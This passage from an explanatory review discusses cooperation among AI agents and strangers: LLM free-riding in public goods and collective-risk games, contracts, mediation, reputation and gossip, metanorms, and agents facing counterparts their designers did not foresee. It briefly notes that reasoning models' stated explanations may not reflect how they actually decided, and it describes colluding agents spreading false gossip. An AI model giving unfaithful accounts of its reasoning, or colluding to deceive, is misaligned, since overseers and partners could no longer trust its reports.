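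Claude players gave slightly more than 2 per round on average, and groups of five Claude players and one Qwen player reached the target in all 30 games. Giving too much also encourages free-riding. Luna gave 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok players, compared with 19.1 when grouped with five players of any other model. Gemini and Claude also gave less when grouped with Grok, but mostly because they stopped once the target was safe, whereas Luna held back from early in the game.

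### Which model would spread?

If businesses copy whichever agent earns most, the way they compare earnings affects which behaviour survives. Huynh and colleagues simulated this copying using the payoffs from the games. A randomly chosen agent compared its average payoff with another agent's, and the more the other agent earned, the more likely the first was to adopt its model.

A player who gives less than the rest of its group always keeps more on average, whether or not the group succeeds (unless a catastrophe is certain). At a risk of 90 per cent, one Qwen player among five Gemini players earned 9.52 on average, and the Gemini players earned 9.16. If the Qwen player had played like the others, all six would have earned 20. But if those six are the whole population, Qwen still looks like the better model to copy because it earned more than the others.

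In a population of 30, a Gemini agent shares a group with the lone Qwen agent 5 times in 29 and earns 20 the rest of the time. It therefore averages about 18.1, well above Qwen's 9.52.

The simulation results were consistent with this logic. With six agents and a risk of 90 per cent, the population consisted entirely of Qwen 47 per cent of the time, more than any other model. The expected success rate was 47 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for a model picked at random. With 30 agents, Gemini took over almost completely and the success rate was 100 per cent. The change came at seven agents, as soon as the population was larger than one group. But these outcomes depend on which models are available. Without Qwen, the small population favoured Luna.

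### Reasoning models that free-ride

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found much more free-riding in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, every player joined one of two groups and contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pot. The pot worked as in Pfattheicher and Keller's game, with the same multiplier of 1.6. In any group of two or more, a player therefore earns more for itself that round by keeping its tokens, unless others then reward or punish it.

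In one of the groups, members could also spend up to 20 further tokens on sanctions. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away. The player who punishes a free-rider pays for it, but everyone in the group benefits if it works, so players are tempted to leave punishing to others. If all seven joined this group, they would earn 52 tokens each if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

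The study compared ordinary language models with *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It counted a player as a free-rider in any round where the player gave 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riding | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
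| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

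The prompt did not give the players a goal, but o1-mini pursued a selfish one. In one explanation, it wrote that the others had been giving about 10 tokens, that its group had no way to enforce cooperation, and that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". A selfish consequentialist would respond to cooperators this way in a single round. But the other six players were also copies of o1-mini, and contributions fell towards zero. The players earned slightly less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

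Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the players' explanations by type. Groups whose contributions collapsed were 32 percentage points more likely than the increasingly cooperative groups to cite the Nash equilibrium, 28 points more likely to argue for free-riding, and 63 points less likely to argue for cooperation.

All the models enforced cooperation more often by rewarding than by punishing, whereas players in the human experiment on which the study was based punished 1.66 times for every reward. The experimenters shuffled the players' labels every round, so no agent could track a particular free-rider from one round to the next.

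Punishment could also reduce earnings substantially. The high-effort version of o3-mini contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens per round but earned 37. Rewards only move tokens between players, so punishments must account for the difference of about 10.5 tokens.

These results are weak evidence that reasoning itself causes free-riding. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and the figures for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini each come from a single run. The study did not compare the same model with and without reasoning. Medium-effort o3-mini is a counterexample, since it never free-rode and always joined the group with sanctions.

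*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of newer models, also gives reason for doubt. It tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 games, and scored their actions, stated reasoning and messages separately. In the public goods game, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 87 out of 100 for its actions, and Speciale, a reasoning version of the same model, scored 89. But Speciale scored only 71 for its messages, compared with 82 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Other reasoning models similarly had strong explanations and weak messages.

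The action scores combine several measures, so they don't show how often each model free-rode. The reasoning scores are also hard to interpret, because Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models tested, graded the explanations, and because a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its decision.

### Unfamiliar partners

Most players in these experiments faced copies of themselves or partners that followed very simple rules. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2024 contest that tested agents with a wider range of unfamiliar partners. All 25 teams had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2, and competed by writing the software around it, such as its memory and instructions.

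The agents took part in simulated conversations, including price negotiations and a workers' dispute. In the dispute, a strike raises everyone's wages if enough workers join, but a worker who stays at work still gets paid. The partners included naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators. The agent was either in the minority or in a group made up mostly of its copies. The teams practised on published scenarios, and the organisers then tested the teams' agents on 14 new ones.

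The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score, to 1, the highest. Only five clearly outperformed a simple "rational agent" that the organisers used for comparison. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The lowest-scoring agents were notably poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour, the skill an agent needs when others free-ride.

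Several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, so they may have tuned the agents to those situations and partners. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced irrelevant text. The low scores therefore reflect the limits of a small 2024 model as well as the difficulty of dealing with strangers.

### Why some models keep giving and others defect

Huynh et al. and Piedrahita et al. seem to disagree, but they gave their models different problems. In the collective-risk game, the group reaches its target if each player contributes 2 units per round. Gemini kept contributing exactly that amount after the researchers removed the hints, presumably because it could calculate it from the target. The public goods game has no such figure, and in standard theory a selfish player gives nothing. Even so, the low- and medium-effort versions of o3-mini settled on giving about half their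 tokens and hardly changed, much like the defaults in the collective-risk game.

The risk of catastrophe does not fully explain the persistent giving. Four models contributed even when there was no risk, and Huynh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jen-tse Huang and colleagues in which contributions to a public good could stay the same even when the good returned nothing.

Neither study's standard prompt stated a goal, so each model had to supply its own. In the stated-goal experiment, adding one paragraph cut Claude's contribution at zero risk from 18 units to almost nothing. Differences in the prompt can't explain why o1-mini and Llama behaved so differently in the public goods game, because both received the same instructions.

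Huynh and colleagues told the models to output only a decision, while Piedrahita and colleagues also asked for a written justification. Writing a justification may lead a model to calculate its payoff before it acts. Huynh and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their models answered questions correctly but played by default. They suggest that a question may prompt calculation, while a request for a move brings out a habit.

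The two studies also had no models in common, and Piedrahita and colleagues ran their study in early 2025. Two of the five models in the collective-risk game, Qwen and Grok, were versions that do not reason before answering. Training could also matter in other ways, as when ordinary reinforcement learning made Piche and colleagues' models greedy.

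## Which arrangements let agents cooperate without knowing each other?

An agent that meets strangers can try to predict them better. Alternatively, its designer can change the situation so that defecting leads to a worse outcome for the defector, which gives even a selfish stranger a reason to cooperate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compare four such arrangements: repeated play, reputation, mediation and contracts. All four leave players free to act as they could before, and none adds payoffs from outside the game. The prisoner's dilemma in their experiments has these payoffs, with the agent's first:

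| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns the agent exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the counterpart does.

### Repetition, reputation and mediation

Repeated play gives the counterpart a chance to retaliate. In *CoopEval*, each round has an 80 per cent chance of leading to another. Any chance above 50 per cent makes cooperation the better choice against a counterpart that defects for good after the agent's first defection. The agent has to recognise the counterpart when they meet again and know what it did last time. It also has to predict how the counterpart will respond to defection, because defecting is the better choice against one that never retaliates.

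Reputation lets third parties retaliate. Each agent meets a new partner every round but can see that partner's record, so an agent that defects today may lose the cooperation of someone it has never met. Records are hard to interpret, though, because an agent that defected may have been punishing a defector. A rule called *standing* deals with this by marking an agent as bad only if it defects against a partner in good standing. An agent applying the rule needs to know what its partner's earlier partners had done, what their partners had done, and so on.

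A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the counterpart delegates, the agent earns 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. If the counterpart acts for itself, the agent earns the same by delegating as by defecting. Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, so the agent doesn't need to predict what its counterpart will do. It does need to trust the mediator to follow the plan, and to check the plan's details, because a mediator that cooperated for a lone delegator would leave it with 0 against a defector.

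### A contract for the prisoner's dilemma

In a contract, the players agree beforehand on payments between them that depend on what each one does. It takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose a player who defects must pay the other an amount *t*:

- If the counterpart cooperates, the agent earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting.
- If the counterpart defects, the agent earns *t* by cooperating. It earns 1 by defecting, because the two payments cancel out.

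Cooperating is better in both cases when *t* is greater than 1. (With Axelrod's payoffs, *t* would have to be greater than 2.) If *t* is 2, the game becomes:

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Agent defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each player's payoff now depends only on its own action, so neither has to predict the other. If both cooperate, nobody pays anything.

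An agent's decision to sign can still depend on what it expects its counterpart to do without a contract. An agent that expects mutual defection gains 1 by signing, but one that is sure its counterpart would cooperate anyway could refuse to sign, defect and earn 3. The players must also know the payoffs well enough to set the payment, and be able to transfer what they value. Money is easy to transfer, but an heirloom may be worth little to anyone except its owner.

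It matters that both players sign the agreement. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that payments each player promises separately do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Discussing the game beforehand doesn't help in theory either, because defecting remains the dominant action whatever the players have said.

### Why cooperation is possible but not certain

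Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four arrangements. It applies to any one-shot game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it. With mediation or contracts, the players can obtain the payoffs of the better outcome in a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best response after every possible history. Repetition, and reputation with full records of partners' partners, also make this possible if the chance of another round is high enough.

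In the proof, every player does its part in the better outcome, and all return to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates. Nobody gains by refusing to carry out this threat, because the original equilibrium consists of best responses. When the ant was impartial, it would have gained by not carrying out its threat to let the grasshopper starve.

The theorem does not rule out universal defection, which remains an equilibrium under all four arrangements. If every player expects the others to defect regardless of history, a good record brings no benefit and defecting is the best response. If every player expects the others to reject all contracts, signing one changes nothing. Whether strangers avoid universal defection therefore depends on what they expect of each other.

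### Fifty thousand decisions

Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two. They told each model to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three other games:

- a public goods game with three players
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns
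- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 and the cheaper one takes business from the other, so each wants to undercut slightly

For mediation and contracts, each player proposed a design and the group voted on which to use. The table shows how much of the possible gain the players achieved, where 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

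| Arrangement | All games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% |
| Reputation, partners' partners too | 23% | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% |
| Mediation | 70% | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% |

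With no arrangement, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost all the time. Under the four arrangements, the models gave mostly selfish reasons for cooperating, such as maximising their own payoff.

The trust percentages measure only how often the first player invested. They don't measure whether the second player was fair, because once the first player invests, the total is the same whether the second shares or keeps everything.

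Contracts also raised the total payoff, but they didn't always benefit every player. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its average varied widely between repetitions. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.64, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. A badly designed contract can make a cooperator transfer points to the other players.

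The players voted on the proposed designs, so one good design was often enough for the whole group. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. Mediation did worse mainly because GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, even when delegating was their best option.

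Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users switching to whichever models earned more. With repetition, mediation and contracts, the share of the gain achieved rose to at least 99 per cent as models that handled the arrangements badly lost users. With no arrangement, it fell from 7 to 2 per cent because the occasional cooperators died out. This kind of simulation assumes a very large population, and in the collective-risk game, copying high earners helped reliable contributors only when the population was larger than one group. The researchers could not run the simulation for reputation, so there is no evidence that such switching would make the two weakest arrangements work.

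### Why changing partners hurt cooperation

With reputation, the models retaliated readily, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they were poor at rewarding good behaviour, and cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except the two Gemini models also free-rode or undercut their partners in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds, so new partners soon had defections to react to.

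Tewolde and colleagues suggest that free-riding may seem easier to get away with when partners keep changing. They also suggest that a few defectors can spoil everyone else's dealings, because later partners have to judge who was at fault in each dispute. The fuller records that the theorem relies on should have helped them judge, but these records reduced the gain from 32 to 23 per cent. Shorter records also tended to work better in follow-up tests on the prisoner's dilemma. The models may have had trouble using so much history.

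### Gossip

Reputation worked far better in an experiment in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The agents play a donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. The two never meet again, and each donor becomes a recipient in the next round. After each meeting, the recipient broadcasts a message about the donor to everyone, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

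A donor that refuses to help saves *c* now but may lose *b* in the next round, once others have heard about it. If γ is the weight it gives to the next round's payoff compared with this one's, helping can be worthwhile only when

$$\gamma b \ge c, \quad \text{that is, when } \gamma \ge \frac{c}{b}$$

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with gossip, cooperation can be an equilibrium in a game with no known end if γ is high enough. If a donor loses 1 by helping and the recipient gains 3, γ must be at least one third. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, for example if donors ignore the gossip. Without gossip, universal defection is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

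With γ set at 0.99, six of the eight models tested never cooperated without gossip. With gossip, five of the eight cooperated at least 94 per cent of the time. The other three averaged between 60 and 73 per cent, with large differences between runs.

Several differences from *CoopEval* could explain this success. Zhu and colleagues report results for one model at a time, while *CoopEval* mixed strong and weak models. Their agents received other agents' judgements as well as a record of moves. The donation game is also simpler than the traveller's dilemma, where reputation had almost no effect. The high value of γ is a less likely cause, because reputation in *CoopEval* worked better, if anything, when further rounds were less likely.

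The wording of the messages seems to matter. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents shared a convention for which digit meant approval. Several models did worse even with the convention.

Gossip can also be false. Zhu and colleagues added two colluders that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the other agents. With most models, the other agents still earned more than the colluders, because they checked gossip against their own experience and stopped helping the pair. In a large network, an agent would have less experience of its own to check gossip against.

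### Norms as forecasts

A norm is a shared rule of behaviour, and an agent can use it to predict what strangers will probably do when it knows nothing else about them. Bench-Capon gives the example of driving on an agreed side of the road. The rule lets a driver make the same assumption about every oncoming driver, instead of having to work out what each one will do from that person's hidden aims and forecasts.

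The assumption sometimes fails, as when an oncoming car swerves around an obstacle. A consequentialist program that saves time by ignoring moves that break the norm will not be ready for such a car. Bench-Capon suggests that the other party is more likely to violate the norm when it would gain more by doing so and is less likely to face an effective penalty.

Keeping to the agreed side of the road is in a driver's own interest as long as others do it. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent gains by breaking a norm of cooperation even when everyone else follows it, so someone has to penalize violations.

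### Who pays to punish?

Suppose that each time one of ten agents defects, the other nine lose 1 point each. Any of the nine could prevent the next defection by punishing this one, but would lose 2 points by doing so. The punisher would end up 1 point worse off, while the other eight would each be 1 point better off. A selfish agent therefore leaves the punishing to someone else, which is called *second-order free-riding*. An impartial agent would punish if that harmed the defector by less than 7 points, the net gain to the other nine.

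One remedy is a *metanorm*, a rule that agents must also punish those who fail to punish. In the example, if the penalty for not punishing is 5, a selfish agent should punish when it thinks its chance of receiving that penalty is above 20 per cent. But enforcing the metanorm may also leave an agent worse off, which again gives it a reason not to punish. Bench-Capon accepts that failing to punish should be punishable, and notes that this puts merciful agents at risk.

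In Robert Axelrod's 1986 simulations, norms survived when he included metanorms. *The evolution of metanorms* replicates his model and generally supports his results. But *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems*, the study behind Bench-Capon's claim that norms collapse without punishment, runs the model for much longer and finds that norms can collapse even though individuals can punish. One way this could happen is that, once everyone obeys, agents that would never punish do as well as those that would. They can then become more common by chance, until defecting is advantageous again.

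The same study criticises Axelrod's assumptions that agents see every violation and punishment and that they can copy one another's private strategies. Neither assumption is realistic for an online market. In the study's own version, agents learn from experience, and an agent must have seen the original offence to punish another for not punishing it.

Agents can also refuse to deal with defectors. Refusing protects the agent that refuses, so it has a selfish motive that a punisher lacks. In *Outcome-based Partner Selection in Collective Risk Dilemmas* (2019), Santos, Mascarenhas and colleagues tested whether people do this. Seventy volunteers each played a group game with two robots, one that always cooperated and one that always defected, and then chose one of them as a partner for a future game. After the group had failed, 34 of 35 people chose the cooperator. After it had succeeded, only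 21 of 35 did, which is close enough to an even split that it could easily be due to chance.

Tolerating defectors may be sensible when a group needs only a certain number of contributors to succeed. In a simulation by Santos and colleagues, agents that cooperated but tolerated defectors after a success were the most common type under a wide range of conditions. Agents that always refused to play with defectors missed games in which the group would have succeeded anyway.

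### Enforcement in an open network

On the internet, a counterpart may be able to leave, change its name or ignore a penalty. Repeated interaction can support cooperation without an outside enforcer, but only if the counterpart returns under an identity the agent can recognise. Reputation depends on identity even more, because a fraudster can clear its record by rejoining under a new name. The models in *CoopEval* would have made this problem worse, since they trusted partners with no record more than partners that had just cooperated.

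A contract needs someone to collect the payments. If a defector owes *t* and the chance of collection is *e*, the expected payment is *et*, so cooperation is the dominant action only when *t* is above 1/*e*. A payment of 2 is enough if collection succeeds more than half the time. If it succeeds one time in four, the payment has to be above 4, and no amount deters a counterpart that is certain to avoid paying. The players could deposit the money in advance, but they would then have to trust whoever held it, just as they would have to trust a mediator.

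A central authority could enforce norms, and *Establishing norms with metanorms* suggests that such authorities arise partly because norms collapse. But it also says that a network may lack one because there are too many interactions to supervise or because members value their privacy. In file-sharing networks, for example, users depend on one another to supply files, yet each can save bandwidth by supplying none.

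A single operator that controls the software can remove the option to break the rules. Bench-Capon describes *electronic institutions*, which any agent may join but which offer only legal moves. An early example was modelled on Barcelona's fish market. If a buyer can't leave without paying, the seller doesn't need to know the buyer's reputation or predict whether the buyer will pay. The protection covers only what happens inside the system, so it would not stop a customer from collecting the goods and then asking the bank to reverse the payment.

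## Can the agent adapt when a counterpart does something its designer did not foresee?

An electronic institution can limit agents to legal moves, but no operator can do this on the open internet, and Bench-Capon doubts that a consequentialist agent can cope there. To illustrate, Bench-Capon gives Aesop's grasshopper a gun. The ant searches its diagram, finds that refusing to give food leads to a feast, and refuses, but the grasshopper then shoots it.

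### The argument from incomplete models

The argument behind the example has five steps:

1. A consequentialist agent predicts outcomes by searching a transition model that its designer supplied.
2. In an open system, it will meet agents whose capabilities and dispositions the designer did not know.
3. Some of them will act in ways that the model leaves out, and the agent will mispredict what follows.
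4. People can adapt on the spot, for example when they see the gun, but this ability is far harder to build into software.
5. The agent is therefore only as effective as its designer's model is complete and reliable.

Changing the standard for a right action doesn't help. With the payoffs used earlier, a selfish ant gets 2 by refusing and 0 by giving. Suppose being shot lowers its payoff by 20. If the ant refuses and is shot, refusing was wrong by its actual consequences, but the ant couldn't have known that in advance. Refusing still looks best by its expected consequences, because the ant's model omits the shooting and so gives it a probability of zero. Refusing also dominates giving on the ant's diagram, because the diagram omits the one state in which giving is better.

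Bench-Capon's second example comes from chess, where a program can assume that its opponent wants to win. A program reaches a position where it can force a draw by repeating moves, or play on and lose unless the opponent makes a mistake. Suppose a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If the opponent has a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake that loses the game, playing on is worth 0.05, so the program takes the draw. But it is playing for a team that needs a win from this game. For the team, a draw is worth no more than a loss, so the program should play on however small the chance of winning.

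In this case, the designer included every move in the program's model but left out the team's aim. As a result, the program predicts a draw, gets one, and never detects an error.

Step 2 is hard to dispute, but steps 1 and 4 are weaker. Bench-Capon treats "unforeseen by the designer" and "missing from the agent's model" as the same thing. They are the same when the designer draws the diagram by hand, but an agent that learned its model from data may represent things its designer never thought about. Some of what looks like human adaptability may also just come from having a larger model. Someone who reacts sensibly to the sight of a gun already knows what guns do, and someone who had never heard of firearms would be in much the same position as the ant.

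A wrong forecast also does harm only if it changes the agent's choice. For example, an ant that was going to share its food anyway is not harmed by failing to foresee the gun.

### Robots that simulate before they move

Alan Winfield's group in Bristol built robots that closely match the agent in step 1. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot with a *consequence engine*, a simulator that predicts the results of each possible next action before the robot acts. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 actions up to ten seconds ahead, for both the robot and anyone nearby.

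The basic scenario has a robot and a person both heading towards a hole. Danger runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right and bump into the person | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If every action is equally safe for the person, the robot picks whatever is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous to the person, which here is a deliberate collision.

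In the experiments, a second robot played the person and the hole was a marked area that only the first robot could sense. Alone, the first robot avoided the hole in every run. With one "person" present, the robot always intercepted it in time. The researchers then added a second "person", equally far from the hole. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post of the same title that, over 33 runs, the robot saved one of the two in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14. It had time to save at least one, but in the failed runs it started towards one, switched to the other and reached neither.

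In these 14 failures, the robot had the actions it needed and correctly forecast that both others were in danger. But it had no rule for choosing between them, a question the researchers left to ethicists, and it made a new decision every half second. In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) criticise designs of this kind for judging single actions or short plans instead of the whole course of behaviour. The criticism fits this robot, which rescued no one even though each of its choices was defensible.

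The simulator assumed that the other robot would keep moving in a straight line at its current speed. That was never exactly true, but the forecast restarted from the real positions every half second, so errors stayed small. The researchers had also programmed the surroundings into the simulator in advance, and the robot could not respond to changes in them.

A later experiment shows what such a robot can do when its model of others is right. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018), a robot had to cross a corridor where five others were moving. With simple obstacle avoidance, another robot was within 22 centimetres of it for 25.2 per cent of the time. With a consequence engine, the figure fell to 2.0 per cent over 54 runs, though the crossing took about 32 seconds instead of 20. The designers had not worked out in advance where the five robots would go, so in one sense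 the robot handled situations that nobody had foreseen. But its simulator ran the same control program as the other robots, so it faced new arrangements of robots whose behaviour it could already model.

The same paper warned that two robots with consequence engines might keep dodging the same way, because each one's simulator in effect treats the other as continuing on its current course. Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018) reports that this happened in between one in ten and one in five simulated trials. In one example, the robots got past each other only after each had turned five times, and Winfield did not yet know what had ended the impasse. These robots lost a few seconds because of a wrong model of the counterpart, whereas the ant lost everything and had no chance to correct its forecast.

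### Learning actions that nobody listed

One reply to Bench-Capon is that the agent can extend its own model. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, work out when this is possible. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a standard model of a single agent choosing actions, defined by states, transition probabilities and rewards. Their version adds actions that the agent doesn't know about. The agent does know that there may be such actions, as a first-time player of a video game does. It can also take an action called *explore*, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action.

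Let *D*(1, *t*) be the probability of finding an action on the *t*-th attempt, when one remains and earlier attempts have failed. The agent can learn to act almost optimally if these probabilities add up to infinity:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} D(1,t) = \infty$$

If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, there are problems that no learning method can solve. In one of their examples, the discovery probability is 1/(*t* + 1)². The chance that the action is still hidden after *t* attempts is then (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1)), which never drops below one half. Other discovery probabilities give very different results:

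| Discovery probability on attempt *t* | Still hidden after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | 54.5% | 50.5% | 50.05% |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Always 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |

A steady 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt starts out worst but ends up best. An agent that tries possibilities at random from a finite list is in roughly this situation. The chance might instead shrink with each failure for someone looking for a proof that may not exist.

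Halpern and colleagues' algorithm, URMAX, assigns the highest possible reward to any action it hasn't tried often enough, so it tries everything. It also explores in each state until the discovery probabilities add up to ln(4*N*/δ), where *N* is the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With one state, a 5 per cent chance of failure and a steady 1 per cent chance of discovery, that means 439 attempts. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) applies the model to robots, which have an enormous number of possible movements but only a few useful ones.

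These results concern the agent's own undiscovered actions. A counterpart's hidden actions differ in two ways. First, the counterpart decides when to reveal them, and a fraudster has an incentive to keep the probability of discovery at zero until the large order arrives. Second, the discovery itself may be the harm, as when the ant learns about the gun by being shot, whereas exploring leaves Halpern and colleagues' agent in the same state.

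Before the first harmful surprise, an agent can learn about a counterpart's hidden actions only from harmless displays of them or from what has happened to others. For example, a shop can read about payment reversals before it suffers one. If the agent survives the surprise, it can add the new action to its model. Learning before or after the surprise doesn't help the chess program unless somebody tells it how the team is doing.

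### What to believe after a surprise

Suppose the shop does find out that customers can reverse a payment. Bayes' rule can't tell it what to believe next, because the rule only redistributes probability among possibilities that the agent already had. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a principle for such cases. When an agent becomes aware of something new, the ratios between its old probabilities should stay the same. For any two events *E* and *F* that it already knew about,

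$$\frac{\pi_1(E)}{\pi_1(F)} = \frac{\pi_0(E)}{\pi_0(F)}$$

where π<sub>0</sub> is its belief before the discovery and π<sub>1</sub> its belief afterwards.

Say the shop thought that 80 per cent of customers pay on time, 15 per cent pay late and 5 per cent never pay. It now gives reversals a probability of 10 per cent. There are two ways to make room for them:

| Outcome | Before | Reversal as a separate outcome | Reversal as a kind of paying on time |
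|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on time and leaves it there | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| Pays late | 15% | 13.5% | 15% |
| Never pays | 5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Pays on time, then reverses | – | 10% | 10% |

Both columns respect the principle. In the middle column, the probabilities of all three old outcomes shrink by a tenth. In the last, paying on time still totals 80 per cent but is split into two outcomes. The last column seems the better description, since a payment that the customer will reverse looks at first like any other prompt payment. The shop has to choose between these descriptions before it can apply the ratios. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a similar lesson from counterexamples by Anna Mahtani, and separates revising the set of possibilities from extending beliefs to the revised set.

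The principle also doesn't supply the most important number, the probability of a reversal. Suppose the shop makes 20 dollars on a prompt payment and 15 on a late one, and loses 100 when it ends up with nothing. Before the discovery, an order was worth 13.25 dollars on average. By the middle column's method, shipping on credit remains worthwhile as long as the probability of a reversal is below about 11.7 per cent. Shipping is therefore worthwhile at 10 per cent but not at 15 per cent, and the estimate has to come from another source.

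Becoming aware of something can also be evidence. When the ant sees the gun, it learns both that guns exist and that this grasshopper has brought one, which makes robbery more likely relative to a peaceful departure. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) handles such cases by combining the growth in awareness with an ordinary update. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that keeping the old ratios is not always appropriate and defend a more restricted principle. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent with slightly less than full confidence in its old probabilities may drop them after a discovery and adopt a different set. For example, a shop that had never heard of reversals might reasonably conclude that it had misjudged its customers from the start.

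All of this applies only once the agent has noticed the new possibility.

### Leaving room for "something else"

An agent could prepare for surprises before they happen by reserving some probability for events it can't describe, like the "virtual" move in Halpern and Rêgo's games. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their own theory to include a decision maker who has a belief about how likely they are to discover an unknown consequence, and who assigns a utility to that consequence in advance.

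Let *x* be the probability that refusing food leads to something unknown, and let *u* be the ant's utility for it. Refusing is then worth 2(1 − *x*) + *ux*, and giving is still worth 0. The ant should give when *x* is above 9.1 per cent if *u* is −20, or above 0.2 per cent if *u* is −1,000. Karni and Vierø derive *x* and *u* from the decision maker's own choices, so the two numbers describe its attitude to the unknown, which a program lacks until its designer supplies it.

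The reserve also has to apply to particular actions. If giving food is as likely as refusing to lead to the same unknown disaster, refusing scores higher by 2(1 − *x*) for any value of *u*, and the ant still refuses. To be useful, the reserve must be based on at least a vague idea of which actions are likely to provoke trouble, and that idea is already part of a counterpart model.

Of the precautions available before the first surprise, a limit on exposure depends least on guessing what the surprise will be. If the shop never gives a new customer more than 100 dollars of credit, it can't lose more than 100 dollars to that customer on credit, whether through unpaid bills, reversals or a trick nobody has invented yet. The shop loses some honest business this way, and a limit doesn't help the ant, whose life is at stake in a single winter.

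An agent can also be too cautious. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* notes that a robot that looked far enough ahead would find danger at the end of every path and stop moving. And the unknown is sometimes good, as in Halpern and Rêgo's example, where the hidden move would have benefited both players. URMAX learns because it treats everything untried as promising, while an agent that treats the untried as dangerous may never learn which dangers were real.

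### Noticing that predictions fail

An agent can also watch for signs that its model is wrong and switch to safer behavior, as with the statistical test of types. This works well when errors are frequent, small and recoverable. Winfield's robots didn't need a test, because they replaced their forecast twice a second.

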